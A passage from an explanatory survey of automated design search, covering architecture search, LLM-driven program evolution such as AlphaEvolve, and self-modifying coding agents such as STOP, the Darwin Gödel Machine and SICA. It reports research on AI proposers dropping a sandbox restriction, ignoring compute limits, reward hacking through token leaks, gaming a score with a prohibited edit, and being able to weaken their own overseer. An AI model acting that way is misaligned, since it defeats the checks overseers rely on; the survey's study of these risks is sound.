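Training the network fully after every change to α would take far too long, so the program alternates between updating α and updating w. When it updates α, it uses a single training step to approximate full training. Each update to α adjusts the strength of every operation at once, whereas Zoph and Le's controller had to try complete designs one by one.

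At the end, the program keeps only the strongest operations. In the example with three operations, it might keep the one that contributed 67% and delete the other two. The search therefore never ran the final design without the deleted operations. Liu and colleagues train this design from scratch. They run the whole search four times with different random seeds and keep the best result. Their search took about four GPU-days on CIFAR-10 and reached an error rate of 2.76%. Earlier searches had reached 2.65% with 2,000 GPU-days of reinforcement learning and 2.55% with 3,150 GPU-days of evolution.

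### How much the space contributes

In 2019, three groups compared such methods with blind proposers. Li and Talwalkar gave random search the weight sharing that DARTS uses, in which all candidate designs share one set of weights, so the program can score a design without training it from scratch. Earlier comparisons had been unfair to random search because one had tried a single random design and another had tried eight.

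Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used unfiltered random sampling as the baseline. They ran each method with ten seeds. Besides DARTS, they tested ENAS, a version of the trained controller that needs less compute, and NAO, which learns to predict how well a design will perform.

| Comparison | Search methods | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
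| Li and Talwalkar, text prediction (perplexity, lower is better) | DARTS 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Li and Talwalkar, CIFAR-10 (error rate) | DARTS 2.76% | 2.85% |
| Yu and colleagues, text prediction (perplexity, lower is better) | ENAS 59.9, DARTS 60.6, NAO 62.0 | 60.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | ENAS 96.8%, DARTS 96.6%, NAO 96.9% | 96.5% |

Random search's lead of 0.2 in the first row means little, since a second run with different seeds gave 56.5. But a proposer that uses a lot of compute should clearly beat random search, and none of these did.

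Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with the average random design on five image datasets. The search method did worse than the random average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. They also trained 214 random cells from the DARTS space, whose accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Changing the training procedure changed accuracy by more than three percentage points, while the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. Using a deliberately poor list of operations lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points.

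These results suggest that the designs' accuracy came mostly from how people had defined the space and tuned the training before the search began. All 214 random cells had an accuracy above 96%, so if that is the threshold for a qualified design, random sampling is enough to find one.

The learned proposers also received poor feedback. Yu and colleagues built a space of only 32 cells and trained each one ten times to find its true performance. The ranking from weight sharing had no correlation with the true ranking. In a larger space of 423,624 designs, they trained the proposers on true scores instead, and the estimated chance of beating random search on the same budget rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. So these proposers could learn which designs were good, provided the scores were accurate.

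Other evidence favours learned proposers. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each in the same space, with 20,000 networks per run, and random search did worst. Bender, Liu and colleagues, in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), found substantial gains over random search on some large, realistic image tasks, but not all. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey, still treats random search as a strong baseline. How well a blind proposer does depends mainly on how common good designs are in the space.

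AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, builds candidates from basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector, instead of ready-made layers. Each candidate is a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, make predictions and learn from examples. The search starts from empty programs, and mutations insert, delete or alter instructions. Working programs are extremely rare in this space, so evolution finds them far more often than random search does. It rediscovered linear models and then small neural networks trained by gradient descent, which people had built into the earlier architecture searches. People still chose the list of operations, the three-part structure and the tasks, but they no longer supplied the learning method.

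### Language models as architecture designers

A language model can propose any layer that it can write as code, and it can draw on earlier designs it learned about in training. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, a system that uses language models in this way to search for variants of linear attention, starting from a human design called DeltaNet. Linear attention is a family of language-model layers whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

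For each proposal, the language model reads one parent design from the ten best so far, four other designs from the next forty, and summaries of past experiments. It also reads three entries from a library of about 150, which the team distilled from roughly 100 research papers. The system picks the entries that best match the weaknesses seen in earlier results. The model then writes the rationale and code together. Before any training, other model calls compare the rationale with the five most similar earlier ones and check the code for errors. A proposal that fails goes back for revision.

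ASI-Arch, a system by Xu and colleagues, trained 1,773 small networks, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet on both measured performance and a language model's judgement. The team retested about 150 at a larger size, counted 105 as better than the existing designs, and then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet over 14 accuracy tests, while Mamba2, a strong human design, gained 0.34.

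That ratio makes a small difference look large, since DeltaNet averaged 51.04 and the winner 52.01. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, averaged 50.46, although it predicted text slightly better than DeltaNet. Because averages can move by half a point in the wrong direction between two respected designs, a one-point gain for the best of five is modest evidence of improvement. The five designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests used during the search but only 0.29 on new ones. They also needed 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly.

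The language model's rating made up a third of the score that guided the search, and it covered elegance and novelty as well as efficiency. Its scale put DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, although DeltaNet had the higher average accuracy in the final results. Xu and colleagues note that the ratings kept rising through the run and take this as a sign of more principled designs. The ratings would also rise if the search were adapting to whatever the language model rates highly.

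The evidence is stronger that the way ASI-Arch prepares its proposals matters. Xu and colleagues gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general system for evolving programs, the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. Replacing the human-made library with one compiled by an AI research tool made no clear difference. The best score with the AI-made library was 2.55, and two runs with the human-made one reached 2.52 and 2.43.

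Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the components of every design by origin. It traced 51.7% to the library, 38.2% to earlier experiments, and 10.1% to the proposer's own invention. Among the 105 best designs, invention accounted for only 6.6%. Those designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, while unusual ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics, were more common among the rest.

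*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. For architecture, it uses a library of the same size and reports the same near-threefold gain over the same baseline, so it adds little independent support.

A more recent system uses far fewer trials. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) describes 16 researcher agents that all run on GPT-6 Astra and share a budget of 80 rounds. Each agent gets one turn, and then a rule divides the remaining rounds between agents that have done well and agents that have had few chances. Up to eight agents work in parallel, but they make proposals one at a time to avoid repeating each other's ideas. They can change how the linear attention layer stores, updates and reads its memory, but not the network's depth, width or feedforward parts.

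With so few trials, each proposal has to be much more likely to succeed. By Cai and colleagues' formula, 20,000 independent draws have an even chance of producing at least one qualified design if each draw has a 0.0035% chance of success. With 80 draws, each needs a chance of about 0.86%, or about 250 times as high.

### What a narrow space rules out

A proposer confined to Real and colleagues' search space cannot rewrite the accuracy calculation, copy test answers into the training data or open a network connection, because no combination of eight operations and a list of sources can express those changes. The share of proposals that are unsafe in these ways is therefore zero, so none gets through even if the filter accepts everything, however long the search runs.

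A restricted search space protects only against the designs it excludes. A permitted cell could still raise average accuracy while doing worse on some important kind of image, and detecting that would require a test.

ASI-Arch searches a more open space because its proposer writes ordinary code. A language model learns by predicting each token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. If a proposed layer lets the network see later tokens, the network can copy the answer and get an excellent but meaningless score. The proposer can write such a layer by accident or as a form of reward hacking, so Xu and colleagues added several checks. The system inspects the code for this error and discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. At the larger size, it also changes later tokens and tests whether the network's internal state at earlier positions changes.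 Each check can miss something, and people had to anticipate the problem before they could write the checks.

An engineer could rule out the leak by giving the proposed layer one token at a time, so that later tokens are unavailable. But that would also exclude code that processes many tokens in parallel, and parallel processing makes these layers fast to train.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that search a much wider space. They rewrite an entire software project for a learned optimiser, a program that learns how to search for good solutions to mathematical problems. The editable code includes the procedure that tests the result, so an agent could propose a change to its own test, which no design in the older search spaces could express.

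A narrow space also excludes improvements its designers did not foresee. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, appeared in 2017. Real and colleagues' 2018 list of eight operations does not include attention, the transformer's central operation, so their program could not have proposed a transformer however long it ran. Such a list is easy to extend, but someone has to think of each addition first. Zoph and Le added a maximum function and a sine function to theirs and got comparable results.

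## Language models as a source of program edits

Program evolution, which AutoML-Zero used to build learning methods, improves programs through repeated mutation and selection. The classic mutation operator replaces the code at a random point in a program with randomly generated code. Unless the program is very short, most such changes break something. A language model trained on code can instead read the program and write a variant whose parts still work together.

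Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced the method of using language models to propose program edits in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, credit that work with showing that a code model can serve as a mutation operator. They also note that Lehman's team paired the model with a quality-diversity algorithm. This kind of algorithm keeps the best candidate of each of many different kinds, so the method included a way to keep proposals varied from the start.

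Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used language models to edit programs in a search for new mathematical constructions. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, using millions of samples from small language models whose prompts contained only earlier solutions. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, while AlphaEvolve performs better with more capable ones.

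### One generation of AlphaEvolve

The user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Comments in the starting program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may edit. Novikov and colleagues illustrate a generation with a program that trains an image classifier.

The system first samples a parent program from its archive, along with a few others as inspiration. The archive combines two older methods. One is MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that groups programs by their features and keeps the best in each group. The other divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole population.

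Next, the system builds the prompt. In the example, the prompt contains an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy, the parent program with 86.2% accuracy, and a request for a new idea to improve the parent. Users can add equations or research papers. The system can also vary the wording at random or have a language model write extra instructions. These instructions evolve in a separate archive, so part of the proposer evolves along with the programs.

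The model replies with a short rationale and a diff, which lists the exact lines to replace and the new lines for each. In the example, one replacement expands the network from three blocks to six, and another swaps the Adam optimiser for AdamW, a common variant that also keeps the weights small. Both are changes that any machine learning engineer might suggest. AlphaEvolve originally used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

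The system then applies the diff and runs the new program, starting with small, easy tests to reject faulty candidates before a full evaluation, which can take around 100 hours of computing. It then saves the program in the archive with its scores and outputs.

Over many generations, such edits can add up to less obvious changes. Starting from a standard optimisation program, AlphaEvolve developed one that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. The 15 mutations that produced this program changed the optimiser, the starting values and the loss function, and added several kinds of random noise.

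### AlphaEvolve on Google's own systems

Google has used AlphaEvolve on the computers and software its AI depends on. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for data centers recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, according to Google Cloud. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the kernels (small programs that run on AI chips) used to train Gemini. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the kernel sped up by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had accounted for about a twentieth of the total.

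AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this change sped up the training of the model that proposes its edits. But the self-improvement was modest, since the edit didn't change Gemini's training data or what Gemini was trained to do. The kernel multiplies large matrices, and a faster version should give the same products, so an engineer could check the edit by comparing outputs. When AlphaEvolve proposed an altered circuit for Google's AI chips, engineers also required verification that the circuit still worked correctly.

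AlphaEvolve's uses have since widened. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it cut the extra data Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20% and produced compiler ideas that shrank software by nearly 9%. In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers, who choose which code it can edit and write the evaluator (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

That division of labour resembles the restricted spaces of architecture search, but it is looser because the markers limit only which lines the proposer can edit, not what those lines do when they run. Edited Python code can replace a function elsewhere in the same running program, including one that computes the score, unless the engineer runs the evaluator separately.

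### Handing the whole step to an agent

In AlphaEvolve, fixed code selects the parents, and the model writes one reply without trying it out. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, give both jobs to a coding agent. They write the older arrangement as

new candidate = Generate(Sample(P))

and theirs as

new candidate = Agent(P, K, f)

Here P is the record of earlier programs and their scores, K is a library of reference documents, and f is the scoring function. The agent decides which programs and documents to read, what to edit and when to run tests, and it can revise its work many times before submitting it.

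Chen and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 for seven days on a kernel for the transformer's attention operation. It tried more than 500 approaches and submitted 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, which experts had tuned by hand for months. The most valuable edit removed a test that skipped rescaling when it wasn't needed. The test saved arithmetic but made groups of threads wait for one another. The new code always computed the scale factor and set it to 1 when no rescaling was needed, which made one form of attention 8.1% faster.

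A version counts as submitted only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best so far. The agent can run the same scoring function beforehand, so it has hundreds of chances to learn what scores well and could have produced a kernel that was fast only on the benchmark. To check for this, Chen and colleagues timed the kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, text length and masking, most of which the scoring function had never covered. It was faster than FlashAttention-4 on 74 of them, by an average of 3%.

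On three other kernel tasks, the agent's results were about 31% better than those of the strongest of three earlier evolutionary systems, with the same hardware and running time. The systems may have made different numbers of model calls in that time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the agent's freedom and how much from extra computation.

Agents also get stuck, so AVO includes a supervisor that reviews the history and suggests new directions when progress stops. Removing the supervisor increased the running time of the agent's kernel for one task from 18.4 to 34.6 microseconds, while removing the reference library increased it only to 18.8. The stuck agents fixed one compilation error only to expose another, alternated between fast but wrong versions and slow but correct ones, or made changes that overloaded the chip's registers.

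### Mutation without selection

In all these systems, selection affects what the proposer reads next, so either selection or the proposer could cause a narrow range of proposals. Gurkan and colleagues removed selection to see what the model does alone. They gave a language model a program, asked for a mutated version, accepted any valid reply, and used it as the input for the next mutation. Each chain ran for 300 accepted mutations.

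The programs control an agent on a grid and use a language with only a few kinds of instruction. One example is

IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)

To separate changes of structure from changes of detail, the researchers also reduced every program to a skeleton. The skeleton of this example is

IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)

Replacing TURN_LEFT with TURN_RIGHT gives a new program with the same skeleton.

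The experiment used 50 wordings of the instruction on each of three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the main model. In another 150 chains, run for comparison, a random operator replaced part of the program with randomly generated code. The random chains visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons on average. Of the language model's chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. The median was about 10 skeletons. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

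Cai and colleagues' formula from the first section shows how much this reduces a search's chance of success. If each new skeleton has a 1% chance of being a qualified improvement, the chance of finding at least one is 76% with 143 skeletons and under 10% with 10, although both chains made 300 proposals. A random skeleton is probably less likely to be useful than one that a model wrote, so this comparison overstates the advantage of random mutation, but a search clearly has fewer chances to find an improvement than it has proposals.

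Wording made a large difference. The researchers repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from the same starting program:

| Instruction | Different programs (average) | Different skeletons (average) |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
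| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The instructions partly explain this result, since many of the 50 wordings were requests for small changes. Only five wordings led to at least 20 skeletons from all three starting programs, and they were all requests for creative, exploratory or structural changes. But neutral wordings also gave narrow results. "Create a new program that incorporates a mutation" led to between 6 and 10 skeletons. And a request for small changes doesn't require the model to go back over the same ones, since 300 small changes in different directions could add up to a large one.

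The starting program had more than the modest effect the paper reports. Five wordings that requested slight or minor changes each produced only 4 different programs from the small starting program, but between 155 and 241 from the large one. A longer program has more details to swap. The number of skeletons stayed between 2 and 7 in all ten chains (five wordings with two starting programs).

Gurkan and colleagues tried the four instructions on seven model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more than the average random chain. Reasoning increased variety in both models that they tested with and without it. However, they ran each combination of model and instruction only once, and newer models may behave differently.

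The results also may not hold for Python, because the experiment's language is tiny and would be rare in training data. The researchers compared only the text of programs, and two programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently. The prompt contained only the current program, so the model had no record of what it had already written, whereas AlphaEvolve's prompts contain several earlier programs and their scores. The experiment does not show how much a longer record or selection would help.

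### What the edits change

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined complete systems, with their archives and selection in place. They recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four evolutionary frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. A language model then sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types, often giving one edit several labels:

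| Type of edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | Adjusts a routine without changing its role |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component and keeps the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Does the same work at lower cost |
| Bug fix | Corrects a defect |
| Pruning | Removes a part |
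| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside library |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that changed an outside library as for other edits, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits, and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. The library figure is the least reliable, because it comes from 104 edits and this was the only label on which the model and a human checker did not agree well. Some of these edits also did much more than change a library. In one, the proposer added two libraries and rewrote the whole optimisation method around them.

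The repetition that Gurkan and colleagues saw in isolated chains also appeared here. In the median run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. In one run, the proposer changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. The true share of exact repeats may be lower than 30% because, according to the paper's appendix, the figure also includes lines that came back with different numbers, and changes to comments or spacing.

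The reply format also affected the mix of edits. On one programming problem, when the model deepseek-reasoner wrote diffs, 20% of its changed lines only restored a deleted line with new numbers, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time.

Because so much of the work is tuning, an ordinary tuning program might do it with less computation. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and adjusted the constants in each using Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing numbers. With only 24 evaluations, this method matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases.

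In one study, researchers replayed 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score, giving a model the original prompt ten times for each. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, but in the median case they recovered 76% of its score. The prompt's contents therefore determine much of a proposal's quality, even when the code varies.

A higher public test score didn't always mean a better program. The researchers took the program with the best public score from each of 30 combinations of framework and programming problem, and ran it on hidden tests. In nine cases, it did worse on the hidden tests than the starting program, despite having improved on the public ones. On one problem, a program from the framework OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while one from ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Both were scored by the same rule, so whether the public gain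 carried over to the hidden tests depended on the edits each framework happened to produce.

### Comparisons with repeated sampling

If evolution mostly revisits and retunes earlier programs, a much simpler procedure might work as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two. Repeated sampling gives the model the same prompt many times. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then puts a random selection of those that ran successfully into the next prompt. Both methods use scores only at the end, to pick the best program.

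| Task | Budget per problem | Elaborate system | Problems on which repeated sampling matched or beat it | Problems on which sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation heuristics | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

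ShinkaEvolve's extra mechanisms for choosing parents and preserving variety gave it no clear advantage, though it ran only once on each mathematical problem, so small differences mean little. In the machine learning competitions, sequential sampling did well and repeated sampling did poorly, which suggests that reading earlier attempts helps there even without selecting the best ones.

How people wrote the prompt and formulated the problem mattered more. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the center. It reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, search had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that a program could search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482,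 an improvement about twenty times as large.

These results resemble comparisons of random search with learned methods in architecture search, except that here every sample comes from a model trained on a vast amount of human-written code. An elaborate search therefore has less to add.

Some evidence suggests that the design of the search can matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an evolutionary system that outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets, but this result compares elaborate systems with each other and doesn't establish that any of them beats simple sampling. Stronger evidence comes from the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve arranged 593. With $20 each, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and the two sampling methods each reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert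 knowledge, so its advantage may have come from long refinement or from hints.

### What familiar code prevents and repeats

A random operator that deletes lines is as likely to delete a permission check as any other line, whereas a language model asked to speed up a function would rarely delete one, because few programmers would. The model's proposals are also usually valid. In the median replay by Pelleriti and colleagues, every program ran and passed the evaluator's validity checks. The model's tendency to write familiar code therefore probably lowers u, the unsafe share of proposals, compared with random editing. This is an inference, since none of these experiments counted unsafe edits.

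The protection is weaker where familiar code is wrong for the task. *CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write programs in which several graphics processors exchange data directly. The interface for this is new, and the models confused it with an older, much more familiar one. Asking them for fast code straight away wasted more than a quarter of the search budget on candidates that failed to compile or froze. In response, the researchers added documentation to the prompt, made the model choose from a fixed list of design options before writing code, and started the search from a version that already worked.

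Those errors were easy to catch because the programs failed. A tendency to produce working but flawed code is harder to deal with, because it can affect every candidate at once. Suppose 20% of proposals contain a certain flaw, and a system draws ten candidates for each change. If the flaw appears independently in each candidate, all ten have it about one time in ten million, and at least one has it 89% of the time. If the flaw instead comes from a tendency that affects all ten or none, both probabilities are 20%.

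Which pattern is safer depends on the filter. If the filter detects the flaw, independent errors are better, because a clean candidate is nearly always available. If it misses the flaw, and flawed programs score higher, independent errors lead to a flawed choice 89% of the time, compared with 20% for the shared habit. However, the shared habit also means that in one case out of five, all ten candidates would have the same flaw, so comparing them would not reveal it.

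Changing the instruction, using several models or turning on reasoning can make the proposals more varied, which helps in the first case and can hurt in the second. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running a proposer without selection before building a search around it. An engineer who does this could also check the few structures that keep recurring for flaws that the filter would miss.

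## Agents that propose changes to their own code

AlphaEvolve edits programs that a user gives it. A coding agent can edit its own harness, since the harness is also a program, and the edited agent can then write the next edit. If the first edit makes the agent a better programmer, later edits may be better too. The systems described here change only the harness, not the model's weights.

### STOP: a program that improves itself

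An early example is *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), which begins with a short program called an improver. The improver takes some code, a utility function that scores code, and a language model. It prompts the model for several better versions of the code, scores each with the utility function, and returns the best.

The improver is itself code, so it can serve as its own input. It then needs a utility function for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average score that an improver I achieves on a set D of ordinary tasks:

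û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Each round runs the current improver on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In STOP, the model reads the improver's code and a description of how the scoring works, but not the tasks. Its instructions are to be creative and make a "novel and non-trivial" improvement. It may change any line of the improver, including the one that picks the best candidate. Each round keeps one program, and nothing outside the improver checks that this program beats the last one.

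The main task was to predict a hidden property of bit strings from noisy examples. With GPT-4, average scores on this task rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 most often proposed beam search, which keeps several of the best attempts and extends each of them. One improver developed on this task also did better than the original on five other tasks, and raised the score on a kind of logic puzzle from 21% to 75%. With GPT-3.5, average scores fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. Some of GPT-3.5's proposals replaced random strings in the code, which did little harm to a short task solution but damaged the longer improver.

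Zelikman and colleagues also checked whether proposals, before any selection, would bypass a safety restriction. They gave the original improver a setting that runs generated code in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access. They had each model write 10,000 independent improvements to this program, then searched the text of each new version for signs that it would run code outside the sandbox. They repeated the test with a written warning against changing the setting.

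| Model | Dropped the sandbox, no warning | Dropped the sandbox, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

No filter had removed any programs, so these results are due to the proposer alone. They estimate u, the unsafe share of proposals, for one kind of unsafe change. The warning made no statistically significant difference. Without a warning, the 95% interval is 0.31% to 0.57% for GPT-4 and 0.07% to 0.21% for GPT-3.5, a gap too large to be chance. Comments in the generated code typically gave efficiency as the reason for the change. A simple text search can misclassify some programs, and both models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

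At these rates, the chance that at least one of 100 proposals drops the sandbox is 34% for GPT-4 and 11% for GPT-3.5.

Selection can favor proposals that ignore limits on computation. In early trials of STOP, Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits. Most generated programs respected them at first, but those that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected them. The proposer's revisions also often left out limits written in the original program, supposedly to simplify the code.

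### The Darwin Gödel Machine: one model diagnoses, another edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a basic coding agent that can run shell commands and overwrite files. It keeps working descendants in an archive and picks parents from it at random, with probability proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With four working children, its weight drops to 0.1. A childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05, so weak agents still get an occasional turn.

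Next, OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the records of a task the parent failed: the log, the parent's patch, and the benchmark's private tests and their results. It is told to find one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not a fix for that task, and it writes this up as a feature request. The parent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then implements it in its own code.

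One request led to an edit tool that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of the whole file. Another led to a retry step that gives the agent up to three attempts in total if its patch is empty or changes only test files. The agent may edit any of its own Python code, but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

A child agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. In 80 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, about 41 of the generated agents (51.3%) met these conditions, and the best score rose from 20% to 50%. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, so a filter that required improvement at every step would have removed them and prevented their line from producing the best agent.

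Because o1 sees the private tests, it could propose building the answers into the agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports finding no sign of this in logs and code changes. The best agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages that was not used to select it, while the original agent solved 14.2%. This suggests that most of the gain did not come from memorized answers.

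The team also tested versions of the system with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Having the original agent make every edit changes the proposer but keeps the archive, and it lowers the SWE-bench score by 11 points. The last two versions keep self-editing but change which agent gets edited. So both the proposer and selection seem to matter. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so random variation in the full system's score is unlikely to explain gaps of 8 points or more on that benchmark. The other versions' scores could vary more.

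The ideas came from o1, which never changed, so the 11-point difference does not necessarily mean that the improved agents had better ideas. When the original agent made every edit, only 26 of the 80 children (32.5%) worked, leaving fewer agents to select from.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyzes these runs and finds that, out of 58 tasks, a typical edit let the agent solve about 7 it had failed and made it fail about 6 it had solved. The version that always edits the latest working agent helps show the average effect of an edit because it doesn't select on score. Its best score was about 23%. In simulations where the average working edit added more than about 0.45 percentage points, the best score was that low less than 5% of the time. The 0.45 figure assumes that the edits' true effects varied by about 2 points. If all edits had the same effect, the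 limit would be about 0.1 points.

Gains of 0.45 points per edit could not account for the full system's 30-point rise. Even if its 41 working agents had formed a single line of descent, the edits would have added only 18 points.

Selecting the best edits can improve an agent even if the average edit has no effect. If edits have an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten improves the agent by about 3 points on average, provided the test can identify it. The reanalysis simulated edits like these under the Darwin Gödel Machine's own rules, and the results were compatible with all three runs it examined. But the simulation used effect sizes and spreads estimated from those same runs, so it shows only that selection could explain the improvement. Even if selection does explain it, the proposer would still matter because it determines how often edits work and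 how much their effects vary.

### A perfect score without a fix

*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a separate experiment on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its history grew long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without using the tool. Agents received scores from 0 to 2 on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to 1 point for not inventing tool calls or results, and only then could it earn the second point, for using tools in every model call.

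In 150 rounds, one line of agents made real progress on the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2.0. Another agent got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it did so by making a change that its instructions prohibited. The change raised the score without fixing the fault.

The proposer produced the change, and the filter's score ranked it above the better repair. A human reader caught it. One case is not enough to estimate how often this proposer would do the same.

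A more useful comparison is between agents that could see the scoring code while modifying themselves and agents that could not. The team found that agents that could see the code more often made changes that raised the score without fixing the fault. Both groups were scored the same way, so the difference came from what the agents read. The paper gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

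### SICA: an open-ended instruction

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system in which the best agent so far reads the archive of earlier agents and their results. Its instructions are to find an improvement and implement it, with no separate diagnosis step. The best agent is the one with the highest utility, which gives a weight of 0.5 to benchmark scores, 0.25 to low cost and 0.25 to speed.

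All the new agents stayed in the archive, but only those with the highest utility so far became parents. Over 15 rounds, the score on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With 50 questions, sampling error alone is about 7 points in either direction.

SICA's agent is allowed to edit its entire codebase, including its overseer, a language model that checks on the agent about every 30 seconds and can stop it if it gets stuck or strays from the task. Running the overseer costs money, and SICA's utility function rewards lower costs, so an edit that weakened the overseer could count as an improvement. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent that edits its harness may remove the safety restrictions in it. The paper recommends keeping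 safeguards outside the harness and reviewing the edited code before use.

### Self-Harness: small edits tied to failures

*Self-Harness* gives the proposer a much narrower task. It tests three models, each of which proposes edits to its own harness. The editable parts include the instructions, tools, guidance on checking work and rules for interrupting a stuck agent.

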